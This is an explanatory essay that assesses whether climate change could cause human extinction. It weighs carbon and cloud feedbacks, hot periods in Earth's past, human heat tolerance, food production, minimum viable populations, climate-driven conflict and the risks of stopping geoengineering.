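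Permafrost holds a very large stock of carbon but is expected to release it slowly. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that thawing would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as CO2 by 2100 for each degree of global warming, with a range of 3 to 41 billion. Three degrees of warming would therefore release about 54 billion tonnes. Since a trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by about 1.65°C, this would add roughly 0.1°C, or 0.2°C at the top of the range. Methane would add a little more, and the thaw would continue for centuries. Permafrost could also collapse abruptly, which would be worse. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) puts the threshold for a large-scale collapse at about 4°C and the extra warming at 0.2 to 0.4°C.

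Ben Poulter of Spark Climate Solutions, quoted in Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026), points out that wetlands and wildfires can add emissions just as thawing permafrost does. He wants closer monitoring of all three. Many earlier climate simulations couldn't show the full effect because modellers gave them a fixed path of CO2 concentrations, which thawing couldn't change. Van Vuuren and Ziehn want modellers to run most of the new scenarios from emissions instead, so that the simulated land and ocean can change how much CO2 stays in the air.

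### The loss of low cloud

Clouds could cause a much larger jump in temperature. Low, flat decks of stratocumulus cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect a great deal of sunlight. These decks persist because they lose heat from their tops. The cooled air sinks, and the stirring brings up moisture from the sea to replenish the cloud. More CO2 and water vapour overhead send more infrared radiation back down, so the cloud tops cool less and the stirring weakens.

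Global models divide the atmosphere into cells far too large to show this stirring. *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, 2019) simulated a small patch of subtropical ocean in enough detail to include it. When CO2 rose above 1,200 ppm, the stratocumulus deck broke up into scattered clouds. The loss of shade warmed the simulated world by about 8°C, on top of the warming from CO2 itself. The deck re-formed only when CO2 was lowered far below 1,200 ppm.

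To simulate clouds in fine detail, Schneider and colleagues used one patch to represent all the subtropical cloud decks and reduced the rest of the tropics to a simple heat budget. They also had to specify how the large-scale winds would respond to warming, because a patch a few kilometres wide cannot generate them. Air sinks over the cloud decks, and warming may weaken that sinking, which helps the clouds survive. When the team included this effect, the clouds broke up only at a higher CO2 level. The 1,200 ppm threshold therefore comes from one idealised setting, and the 8°C figure depends on scaling up from it.

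Researchers have since given the result very different weight. Kemp and colleagues cite it as a reason to study extreme warming, while Armstrong McKay and colleagues left the cloud decks off their list of sixteen tipping elements. The usual high-CO2 test for global models can't resolve the difference, because it quadruples CO2 from the preindustrial level to about 1,140 ppm, just below the level at which the deck broke up.

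Halstead ranks cloud loss among the most worrying tipping points. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die, but finds it hard to construct a realistic scenario that reaches 1,200 ppm. The fuel figures support that doubt for this century. Raising the concentration from about 430 ppm to 1,200 ppm would take around 2.5 trillion tonnes of carbon if two thirds stayed in the air, which is over two and a half times the fossil carbon in the new high scenario. But 2.5 trillion tonnes is within the usual range of estimates for recoverable fuel. Burning all of that fuel could therefore destroy the cloud decks as well, and raise warming from 7°C to 15°C.

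### The "Hothouse Earth" hypothesis

In *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018) proposed that these feedbacks might set each other off. If warming passed some threshold, perhaps as low as 2°C, thawing ground, dying forests and melting ice would keep warming the planet even if people stopped emitting greenhouse gases. Over centuries or millennia, the planet would settle into a "Hothouse Earth", some 4 to 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, with seas 10 to 60 metres higher.

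Steffen and colleagues estimated a modest effect for this century. In a world that has warmed by 2°C, they calculated that carbon feedbacks would add 0.47°C by 2100, with a range of 0.24 to 0.66°C. Weaker uptake of CO2 by land and sea accounts for about half of that. If this extra warming triggered further warming in the same proportion, the total would level off at around 2.6°C. Their hypothesis therefore depends on later feedbacks being stronger than the early ones, and they presented such a cascade as a possibility to investigate. The IPCC's 2021 assessment found no such global threshold in projections for this century, in which warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions.

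Ripple, Wolf and colleagues restated the case in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* (2026), arguing that parts of the climate system may be closer to tipping than scientists had believed and that not knowing the exact thresholds is a reason for caution. This is a sound argument for cutting emissions but a weak one for extinction, because the hothouse in the original paper is a stable climate, much cooler than several in which mammals have lived.

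Some tipping points would do harm without adding much heat. Halstead cites a 1 to 5% chance that the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapses at 4°C of warming, and thinks the models probably underestimate that chance. A collapse would cool the lands around the North Atlantic and could weaken the monsoons that farmers in India and West Africa depend on.

### Hot periods in the Earth's past

Climate models include only the feedbacks that modellers know how to represent. Rocks and fossils record the combined effect of all feedbacks, including any nobody has identified, so past hot periods are a useful check on claims about runaway warming.

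| Period | Warmth | Speed of warming | What died |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Permian, 252 million years ago | Rose by about 10°C | Probably tens of thousands of years | Over 80% of marine species and most land vertebrates |
| Middle of the Cretaceous, about 90 million years ago | Up to about 20°C above preindustrial | Millions of years | Some marine groups as deep water lost oxygen; no major mass extinction |
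| Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago | Rose by 5 to 6°C from an already hot climate | Several thousand years | 30 to 50% of single-celled seafloor species in one major group; few land mammals |
| Early Eocene, 53 to 49 million years ago | 10 to 18°C above preindustrial | Millions of years | No mass extinction |

The high figure for the Cretaceous comes from *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature* (Judd, Tierney and colleagues, 2024), and other reconstructions give lower temperatures. Halstead notes that the planet has been more than 17°C warmer several times. In the early Eocene, relatives of alligators lived on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, and in the Cretaceous a temperate rainforest grew within about 1,000 kilometres of the South Pole.

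The warming of 56 million years ago is the closest parallel to the present, because a large pulse of carbon entered the air and ocean. Estimates of the pulse range from about 3 trillion tonnes to more than 10 trillion, as much as or more than all the fossil fuel that people could recover. The temperature levelled off and then fell back over the next 100,000 to 200,000 years, which suggests that a few degrees of warming are not enough to set off an unstoppable release of carbon or loss of cloud. Mammals came through the warming well. The first known horses and primates spread across the northern continents, and some lineages evolved smaller bodies in the heat.

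The end-Permian extinction is the strongest evidence on the other side. Eruptions in Siberia released huge amounts of CO2 and other gases, and the oceans warmed until much of the water held too little oxygen for the animals in it. Halstead observes that rapid warming coincided with ecological disaster before the Cretaceous began 145 million years ago, but has not done so since. He discusses a theory that life was more fragile in the earlier period because of its ecosystems and the arrangement of the continents. If the theory is wrong, the later record is less reassuring than it looks. Even so, the oceans remained through the worst extinction known, so the warming did not become a runaway greenhouse effect. Some of the small land animals that survived were ancestors of the mammals.

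The warming of 56 million years ago is an imperfect comparison for today's because it was much slower. Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos (2016), in *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years*, estimated that the carbon released then entered the air over at least 4,000 years, at about 1.1 billion tonnes a year or less. People now emit around ten times as much each year. Warming of 5.6°C over 4,000 years is 0.014°C per decade, so the present rate of a quarter of a degree per decade is about 18 times faster. Species would now have decades rather than millennia to move or adapt.

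### What survival shows, and what it doesn't

Speed matters much less to whether warming could run away, feeding on itself without limit. That depends mainly on how hot the planet gets and how much CO2 the air holds, and the geological record covers both. Even the 15°C of warming in the burn-everything case with cloud decks lost falls within the range for the early Eocene. If cloud decks did break up in those past climates, as Schneider and colleagues think possible, the temperatures in the table already include the effect. Losing today's ice sheets and permafrost, which the Eocene lacked, would add warming, but only once. This supports Halstead's conclusion that warming of 2 to 4°C would not trigger a runaway feedback that makes the world uninhabitable.

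The geological evidence has two limits. First, the Sun brightens by roughly 1% every 110 million years, so the same CO2 concentration would produce a hotter planet now. The difference is only about 1 W/m² since the Eocene but about 5 W/m² since the end of the Permian, which is more than the effect of doubling CO2, so the oldest hot periods are the weakest precedents. Second, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that observers can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived every past catastrophe. Even if runaway warming were common on planets like Earth, we would find none in our own record. This weakens the inference from Earth's survival alone that runaway warming is unlikely. It has less effect on the evidence from measured temperatures, which also agree with the physical theory.

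The survival of mammals is much weaker evidence that people could keep farming. A species persists if a few thousand members find somewhere to live and breed. Eocene animals could move towards the poles over many generations as the climate warmed, and no record survives of how many starved. Before farming began, the Earth supported perhaps a few million people. It now supports more than eight billion, and Hausfather gives a peak of 10.1 billion around 2080 in the medium scenario. People get about half of their calories from wheat, rice and maize, which farmers bred over the past 10,000 years in an unusually steady climate. A hothouse climate that left 99% of humanity without food could still leave tens of millions of survivors, and the fossil record would show that the species had survived.

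## Physiology and food: could people survive on a much hotter Earth?

Mammals have lived through hothouse climates, but humans never have. To survive in one, people would have to keep their bodies cool and grow enough food.

### How a body gets rid of heat

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat. Blood carries this heat to the skin, where it escapes into cooler air or is removed by evaporating sweat. On a 40°C day, the air is hotter than the skin and warms it, so sweat has to do nearly all the cooling. Sweat evaporates quickly in dry air but hardly at all in air nearly saturated with water vapor.

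Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, depends on both heat and humidity. Air at 40°C has a wet-bulb temperature of about 23°C at 20% humidity and about 35°C at 70%.

Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, proposed that people couldn't survive for long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object can't lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, even if the object is wet and the wind is strong. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin has to be at 35°C or below for heat to flow outwards from the core. Above the proposed limit, even someone resting naked in the shade, soaked with water in a gale, would therefore slowly overheat. People can store the extra heat for only a few hours, and a core temperature of 42 to 43°C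 is lethal. Sherwood and Huber thought their limit might be a degree or two off.

### From one body to the planet

To see how close the world was to this limit, Sherwood and Huber used weather data from 1999 to 2008 to find each place's yearly peak wet-bulb temperature. No peak passed 31°C, and the most common was 26 to 27°C. Deserts are hotter than rainforests but much drier, so their peaks are similar. Peaks probably go no higher because air that is hot and humid enough rises and sets off storms that cool the ground.

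Sherwood and Huber then ran a climate model at several CO2 levels. The yearly peaks rose by 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the planet as a whole. A 5°C rise would push the peak past 35°C in some places, and that takes about 7°C of global warming (5 ÷ 0.75). The most common peak would have to rise by 8.5°C to reach 35°C, which takes about 11°C of global warming. They concluded that small zones would cross the limit at about 7°C of warming, and that at 11 to 12°C the areas past the limit would contain most of today's population. They measured warming from a decade that was already nearly 1°C warmer than preindustrial times.

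In more detailed models, some places first pass a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C at less global warming than in simpler models. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that later studies found the Persian Gulf and South Asia could pass it at 3 to 4°C of warming, though not every year. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* notes that parts of both regions have already had brief spells near or above 35°C.

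### Tests in heated chambers

The 35°C limit came from theory. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34 at Pennsylvania State University. The volunteers wore T-shirts and shorts, swallowed a capsule that measured core temperature, and pedalled gently to imitate everyday activity. After half an hour, the team raised either the humidity or the air temperature every five minutes until the volunteer's core temperature began to climb steadily.

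The test had six versions, with eight or nine people in each. In humid air at 36 to 40°C, the climb began at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6°C. In drier air, it began at wet-bulb temperatures of 26 to 28°C, when the air temperature had reached 44 to 51°C.

*Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) helps to explain why these results were so far below Huber's own limit. It points out that real people wear clothes, move about and sweat unevenly. The volunteers' skin also reached 36 to 38.5°C, which made it harder for heat to leave the core. In hot, dry air, they gained heat from the air faster than their sweat could remove it. The volunteers lived in a mild climate, so people used to heat would probably do better. Even fairly healthy adults over 65 did worse in a follow-up study.

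The Penn State team estimated that a rising core temperature takes five to seven hours to become dangerous, according to an AFP report carried by RTÉ. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested longer exposures in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. They found the threshold for each of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3°C, then exposed each volunteer to conditions slightly above it (about 33.7°C) and slightly below it (about 30.9°C) for up to nine hours each. Above the threshold, core temperature rose continuously and would have reached 40.2°C, a level associated with heat stroke, within ten hours. Below it, core temperature still rose, but so slowly that reaching 40.2°C would have taken more than a day. The threshold therefore seems to mark a change in how fast people overheat rather than a sharp line between safe and deadly conditions.

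Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*, argue that tests with five-minute steps raise the humidity too quickly. If it rises again before the body has adjusted to the last step, a core temperature that would soon have levelled off can look as if it will keep climbing. They tested 26 young adults in air at 42°C, once with five-minute steps and once with hourly steps after a four-hour wait. The slower test put the limit about 3.5°C higher, and long exposures of other volunteers to fixed conditions supported the higher limit. Adding 3.5°C to the Penn State figure for humid air would bring it to about 34°C, close to the original theoretical limit, though the conditions were not the same.

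The two findings are hard to reconcile. If the quick tests were too strict, Meade's volunteers should have stayed stable below their thresholds, but they didn't. Because the groups were so small, the safest conclusion is that healthy young adults' limit in humid heat is between 30 and 35°C.

Models of the body support the lower limits in dry heat. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates survival limits of 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones. The limits fall furthest below 35°C in dry air.

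Chamber tests can show when a healthy volunteer stops coping with heat, but experimenters end them long before anyone is in mortal danger. The tests also provide little evidence about the effects of months of acclimatisation. Many people die in heat that the volunteers would have tolerated. Huggel and colleagues note that people died in the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C. A lower limit on heat tolerance therefore mainly raises the expected number of deaths and has much less bearing on whether anyone would survive.

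### A dangerous day or an uninhabitable place

Sherwood and Huber wrote that 10°C of warming would probably nearly halve the Earth's habitable land. They judged each place by its yearly peak, so a region that passed 35°C on one afternoon a year would count the same as one that stayed above it all summer. People in the first region would need somewhere cool to wait out the heat, while people and their animals in the second would need artificial cooling for months.

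80,000 Hours reports that at 12°C of warming, most of the land where people now live would be too hot to survive outdoors on at least a few days a year. It also reports that at 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate. The tropics would then be close to uninhabitable in the ordinary sense, at least for farmers.

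The chamber results make it more important to distinguish places that sometimes exceed the heat limit from places that are uninhabitable. Using the lower limits from the chamber, Vecellio, Huber and Kenney report that large populations in South and East Asia, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa will face heat beyond those limits at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. Parts of the Americas follow at 3°C and Australia at 4°C. The first group of regions is home to billions of people, and the world has already warmed by 1.4°C. If passing the limit for a few hours a year made a place uninhabitable, much of Asia would soon be empty, which nobody expects.

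### Could people adapt or move?

One argument that people could survive on a much hotter Earth is that they already adapt to extreme heat. 80,000 Hours quotes a former resident of Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, one of the most heat-stressed inhabited places on Earth, who said he and his friends became nocturnal each summer. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* warns that a single heat threshold can overstate the danger because people protect themselves with technology and buildings. Such a threshold can also understate the danger, since few people are as healthy, inactive and lightly dressed as the theory assumes.

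Some of these habits would help less in a hotter world. In extreme humid heat, the wet-bulb temperature at night is typically only 2 to 3°C below the daytime peak, so being active at night avoids the sun but gives little relief from the humidity. Sherwood and Huber also doubted that air conditioning would be enough. Billions of people could not afford it, it wouldn't protect outdoor workers or most livestock, and a power cut could be fatal. These are strong reasons to expect mass death or migration, but for "most of humanity", in Sherwood and Huber's words, rather than all of it. Extinction would require everyone to need cooling and the cooling to fail for all of them.

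People could also move to highlands, cool coasts or the far north and south. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have remarked that people would move towards the poles. These places would be cooler than the tropics but not necessarily comfortable. In the simulation that corresponds to about 10°C of warming, even Siberia's yearly wet-bulb peaks were higher than any in today's tropics, and above the 30.6°C at which the Penn State volunteers began to overheat. Settlers there might need to shelter on the worst days, though most of the year would be far cooler.

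Toby Ord considers 20°C of warming, more than even burning all fossil fuels and losing the cloud decks would produce. He concludes from Sherwood and Huber's analysis that some coasts and high ground would still be survivable, and finds it hard to see how heat stress alone could cause an existential catastrophe. By a rough calculation, if yearly peak wet-bulb temperatures still rose 0.75°C per degree of warming, the peaks would be 15°C higher, and only places where they are now below 20°C would stay under 35°C.

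Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, agrees that people might endure such heat but objects that survivable temperatures don't guarantee survival. The cool areas might have poor soil, steep ground or the wrong weather for crops. People might also fail to use an available means of survival. Baum notes that the writer Mark Lynas found few options for habitable land at just 5°C of warming. Lynas still considers extinction unlikely at that temperature, though he thinks societies will probably collapse globally at 4°C.

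Rising seas would flood some refuges on low coasts, but the vast majority of today's land would remain above water even if all polar ice melted. The highest estimate 80,000 Hours found for the resulting rise is about 80 metres, which would flood fifty of the world's major cities over many centuries.

### How many people are enough?

A species can recover from a very small population, but nobody knows the minimum for humans. Conservation biologists have long used the rule of thumb that 50 breeding adults can avoid serious inbreeding for a few generations and 500 can keep enough genetic variety for the long term. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) pooled estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals. Larger populations are safer partly because a bad winter or an epidemic is less likely to kill every member.

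Estimates of the smallest viable human population come mostly from research on interstellar travel. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri b* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives a minimum of 98 people, if the crew carefully controls who has children with whom. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) recommends about 40,000, to leave room for accidents and disease. The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, and neither study closely matches the situation of survivors on Earth, who would not have to maintain a ship but would also have no advance plan.

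Even the cautious figure of 40,000 is only about one in 200,000 of the people now alive. But the survivors would have to live close enough to meet and have children. Forty thousand people scattered in isolated groups of 50 would be in much greater danger of dying out than a single community of 5,000.

### Growing food at 4°C and above

Crops have heat limits too. Photosynthesis and other reactions fail when it gets too hot, and rice, wheat and maize each die above a certain temperature. Heat and drought reduce harvests long before temperatures get that high.

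The best-studied hot scenario is the coal-heavy SSP5-8.5, which reaches about 4 to 5°C of warming by 2100. *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier in new generation of climate and crop models* (Jägermeyr, Müller et al., 2021) projects that in this scenario maize yields fall by 24% by the end of the century, while wheat yields rise by 18%, helped by the extra CO2 and longer growing seasons in the north. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) instead uses data on how real harvests have responded to weather. It estimates that high emissions would leave staple crop yields in 2100 about 24% lower than without warming, even after farmers had adapted, with heavy losses in today's most productive regions.

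The two studies disagree about wheat, which matters a great deal to the countries that export it, but neither projects anything close to a world without harvests. Around a third of the calories in the world's crops now go to animals, and yields may keep improving for other reasons, so a loss of a quarter wouldn't mean that a quarter of humanity dies. Halstead expects better technology to outweigh the damage, leaving food consumption per person higher than today even at 4°C of warming.

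His optimism goes further than the projections he illustrates it with, which stop in 2050, before the world could plausibly reach 4°C. An average can also hide famine. According to an IPCC report cited by 80,000 Hours, climate change will probably put hundreds of millions more people at risk of hunger by 2050. People usually starve because they can't get or afford food, so a fall in production could kill many of the poor even while the rich still had grain to feed to cattle.

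Far fewer studies consider warming well above 5°C. 80,000 Hours thinks that more than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with similar climates. One expert it consulted guessed that 13°C of warming would kill hundreds of millions of people through droughts and failing harvests.

*International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality in a runaway global warming scenario* (Richards, Gauch and Allwood, 2023) gives a far higher estimate, that about 6 billion people would starve by 2100 if warming reached 8 to 12°C or more. "Runaway" in the title refers to that temperature range, not to the oceans evaporating. The estimate is conditional on that warming, which is extremely unlikely by 2100 under current policies.

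The main criticism of the six billion estimate is that it holds the area of cropland and the use of land fixed. It assumes that farmers lose harvests in the tropics but do not plough up newly warm land in Canada or Siberia, which raises the death toll, perhaps by a great deal. But Baum's point about soil applies here as well. Much of the far north has thin or waterlogged soil, and clearing it, draining it and building roads would take decades, too long to prevent starvation. Six billion is therefore better read as a possible death toll if farming failed to move than as a central estimate. The expert's guess of hundreds of millions is no firmer, since it comes from one person and has no published model behind it.

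### Why billions of deaths would not mean zero survivors

Even if Richards and colleagues are right, more than 2 billion of today's 8 billion people would be left, and more if the population had grown by then. Their estimate does not imply that a few more degrees would kill the rest, because the last survivors would be the people living where the climate was mildest and food easiest to grow, or those with the best stores and defences. Each death would also leave more land for the people who remained.

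A small population needs very little land. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or around 0.2 hectares per person. At that rate, Smith's 40,000 people would need 80 square kilometres, a square about 9 kilometres on each side. If they lost modern fertiliser and machinery and yields fell by 90%, they would need 800 square kilometres. Anyone arguing that extreme warming would starve everyone would have to show that no area of that size would remain farmable anywhere, or that nobody could reach and hold it.

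Estimates of billions of deaths rest on totals and averages, such as the world's grain harvest or the number of people exposed to dangerous heat. Those figures are almost no help in judging conditions in the most habitable places left. Even a perfect forecast of the global harvest would not show whether 40,000 people could live in Patagonia. Assessing extinction risk requires evidence about how hot the worst years would be in such refuges, whether crops would grow there, and what could destroy all of the refuges.

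That last question depends on whether the refuges would fail together. Suppose there are 20, and each has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 20 die out is about 12% if their fates are independent, but 90% if a single cause decides them all. Heat and bad harvests vary with latitude, altitude and distance from the sea, so they are unlikely to strike every refuge equally. But a war or pandemic that began in the crowded, hungry parts of a hotter world could reach places that the heat did not.

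## History and conflict research: the indirect routes

Even if warming left some refuges habitable, it could still contribute to extinction by causing or worsening another disaster that reached them. Failed harvests could lead people to fight over food, land and water. If the fighting grew into a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests on the other side of the world. Poor and disorderly states would be slower to contain a pandemic, and people fleeing heat or hunger could spread it. A hotter and less stable climate would also make it harder for a society to recover from an unrelated disaster, such as a volcanic eruption.

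### A chain from failed harvests to extinction

The nuclear route would need at least five steps to end in extinction. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The imaginary forecaster behind these figures sees a 10% chance that the coming century will be "fragile", with weak governments, little trust between states and small food reserves, and a 90% chance that it will be "sturdy". The last column is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is.

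| Step (all probabilities invented) | Sturdy world | Fragile world | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvests fail in several major grain regions at once | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| The food crisis leads to a war between nuclear powers | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| They use a large part of their arsenals | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Smoke causes a famine that brings down governments everywhere | 5% | 55% | 10% |
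| Every surviving group dies out | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 500,000. Several steps look plausible on their own, but the whole chain is very unlikely, so a detailed story about how warming could kill everyone is poor evidence that it will.

In this example, though, 1 in 500,000 is too low because the steps are correlated. Each step is more likely in a fragile world. Once harvests have failed and nuclear powers have gone to war over food, the forecaster should be 89% sure that the world is fragile and should raise the probabilities of the later steps. The chance of all five steps is about 1 in 240 in a fragile world and 1 in 9 million in a sturdy one. Weighting those figures by the probability of each world gives about 1 in 2,400, which is 200 times the first estimate.

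Correlation between the steps can make the chain more likely, but no more likely than its least likely step, which here is the 1% chance that every surviving group dies out. A full estimate would also have to add the other routes and exclude wars that would have happened without warming. Halstead is one of the few people to have published an estimate of the total indirect risk.

### Heat, drought and civil war

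Researchers know most about the early part of the chain, and about fighting within countries. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) pooled the judgements of eleven leading scholars, many of whom had previously reached opposing conclusions. Each gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. Their best estimates of the share of civil-conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20%. Of 16 possible causes, they ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence as the most influential. They ranked climate low and were less sure about its influence than about that of any other cause.

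They expected climate to matter more in future. Their average estimate was that it had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial rise at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C, though individual answers for 4°C ran from 10 to 50%. These figures assume that societies stay as rich or poor as they are now.

The scholars had little confidence in any particular explanation of how climate leads to conflict. A drought can make rebellion more attractive to farmers who have little left to lose. It can also push neighbours to cooperate over water, or leave an armed group too short of food to fight. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's review of the field, *Climate and Conflict* (2025), concludes that whether climate pressures cause violence depends on a country's economy and politics.

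Statistical studies usually compare the same place in hotter and cooler years, which removes the influence of lasting differences between places. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) combined 47 such studies of civil wars, riots and other fighting between groups. A year one standard deviation hotter than normal, which comes roughly one year in six, raised conflict by about 5%. If a district normally had a 10% chance of fighting, a hot year would raise that chance to 10.5%. In 2013, members of the same team published an estimate about twice as large, based on 21 studies.

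A few degrees of warming would be a much bigger change than one hot year, especially in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from year to year. But nobody can simply scale up the 5%, because people may adapt to a lasting change in ways they can't to a sudden one. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review of possible causal pathways, notes that most research concerns short-term swings in the weather. But Burke and colleagues find that studies covering longer periods tend to show larger effects, which suggests that people don't adapt automatically.

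Higher incomes seem to weaken the link between heat and violence. In *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), a study of Africa from 1989 to 2019, heat raised the risk of conflict much less in countries with higher national income. In Mexico, hot weather had less effect on the murder rate after the government began giving cash to poor families. This is encouraging if poor countries' economies keep growing, but warming could itself slow that growth.

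Ferguson, Burke and colleagues (2025) modelled that possibility in *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa*. In their model, conflict damages the economy and a weaker economy leads to more conflict. On a high-emissions pathway, warming raised the incidence of conflict in Africa by 5.1 percentage points, and about 82% of that increase came from the interaction between conflict and economic growth. A forecaster who studied the two separately would miss most of the increase. This is an example of correlated links, although the 95% range for the increase runs from 0.2 to 13 points and the pathway assumes more emissions than current policies imply.

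Other recent work also finds that climate plays a real but limited role in conflict. In *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning*, stable background conditions accounted for more than 96% of the model's results, and unusual weather for a little over 2.5%. A May 2026 study of data from 1950 to 2023 found that drought beyond critical thresholds raises the risk of armed conflict in vulnerable regions, according to the Inside Climate News article *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*. Climate scientist Justin Mankin told the outlet that climate affects when and where existing weaknesses turn violent, but that social and political conditions matter far more.

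The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service, reports 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most ever recorded, at the end of an exceptionally warm decade. This is weak evidence that warming causes conflict, since much else changed over the same years.

### War between states

The second step in the chain requires a war between nuclear powers, and the evidence on civil conflict is a poor guide to that. Many civil wars begin because a government is too weak to stop a rebellion, whereas a nuclear power goes to war when a functioning state decides to. Mach and colleagues left out wars between states because different kinds of violence have different causes.

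Little other research fills the gap. In *Security implications of climate change*, Von Uexkull and Buhaug (2021) reviewed a decade of research and listed disputes between states among the understudied outcomes. In *What have we learned about climate change and interstate conflict*, a review in a student journal, Lambert found little consensus and argued that the pathways are hard to identify because warming causes many stresses at once. Wars between states are also rare. Nuclear powers have fought each other directly only a few times, including the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999, and none of those clashes became a nuclear war. No data could therefore confirm or refute the invented 5% in the table.

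Kemp and colleagues mapped where extreme heat, weak government and dangerous materials might coincide. On a medium-high emissions pathway, around 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. Many of those places are in states that are already unstable. The map also marks the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, which they call a rough proxy for nuclear and biological hazards. It does not show how often these overlaps would end in war or an epidemic.

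There has also been little research on the pandemic route. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 of which discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

The later steps of the nuclear chain depend on how badly smoke would cool the planet. According to Baum, the first models, in 1983, showed temperatures falling by up to 35°C in the middle latitudes, but later ones show about 10°C. Ord is inclined to think that some people would survive in places such as New Zealand and parts of Australia, and might keep their technology and institutions. Baum objects that much of that technology depends on global supply chains. This is a stronger objection to a quick recovery than to survival, because farmers can grow food without imported electronics.

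### What past collapses show

Kemp and colleagues include "warnings from history" among their reasons for concern, because changes in climate have contributed to the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, give the Maya, the Khmer and Old Kingdom Egypt as examples. All were sophisticated societies, and the changes in climate they faced were small compared with 3 or 4°C of global warming.

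It is hard to establish how much the climate was to blame. *Rainfall, temperature, and Classic Maya conflict* used carved inscriptions to trace changes in the level of warfare, and found that trends in annual rainfall had no effect on it. The study leaves open whether individual severe droughts caused short bursts of fighting. Selection bias is another problem, because societies that collapsed during a drought attract more attention than societies that survived one. Mach and colleagues see the same bias in research on modern conflict.

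Even if climate caused all three collapses, none came close to causing extinction. Millions of people speak Mayan languages today, and Egypt had a strong central state again within about two centuries. The collapses were also regional, so people could leave and neighbouring societies carried on. These cases therefore can't show what would happen if every society failed at once.

The modern world differs from those societies in ways that could help or harm it. A country with a failed harvest can now import grain, but a failure in one place can also spread, as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 did. For this reason, Kemp and colleagues urge care in drawing lessons from premodern cases. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra suspect that global connections may leave modern society more vulnerable than earlier societies were.

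### If artificial cooling stopped

Their paper is mainly about a disaster that begins with an attempt to control the climate. Aircraft or other devices could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. One estimate puts the cost at only several billion dollars a year. But the particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep spraying, and CO2 may keep building up in the air in the meantime.

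If the spraying stopped, simulations suggest the planet would warm by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared, until it was as hot as it would have been without the spraying. Every government would have a strong reason to prevent that, so Baum and colleagues consider a disaster that leaves nobody able to continue the spraying. If one country ran the programme and collapsed, others could take over. A programme run by many countries would stop only after something worse than either world war, since both wars left major industrial countries with their technology intact. A severe pandemic or a large nuclear war might be enough.

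The survivors would probably be in remote farming communities. They would run out of fuel and fertiliser and go back to working by hand. Then the rapid warming would begin. A crop that suited a valley one year might fail there a few years later, and farmers would have no forecasts to plan by and perhaps no seed for other crops. Baum and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out extinction, but describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

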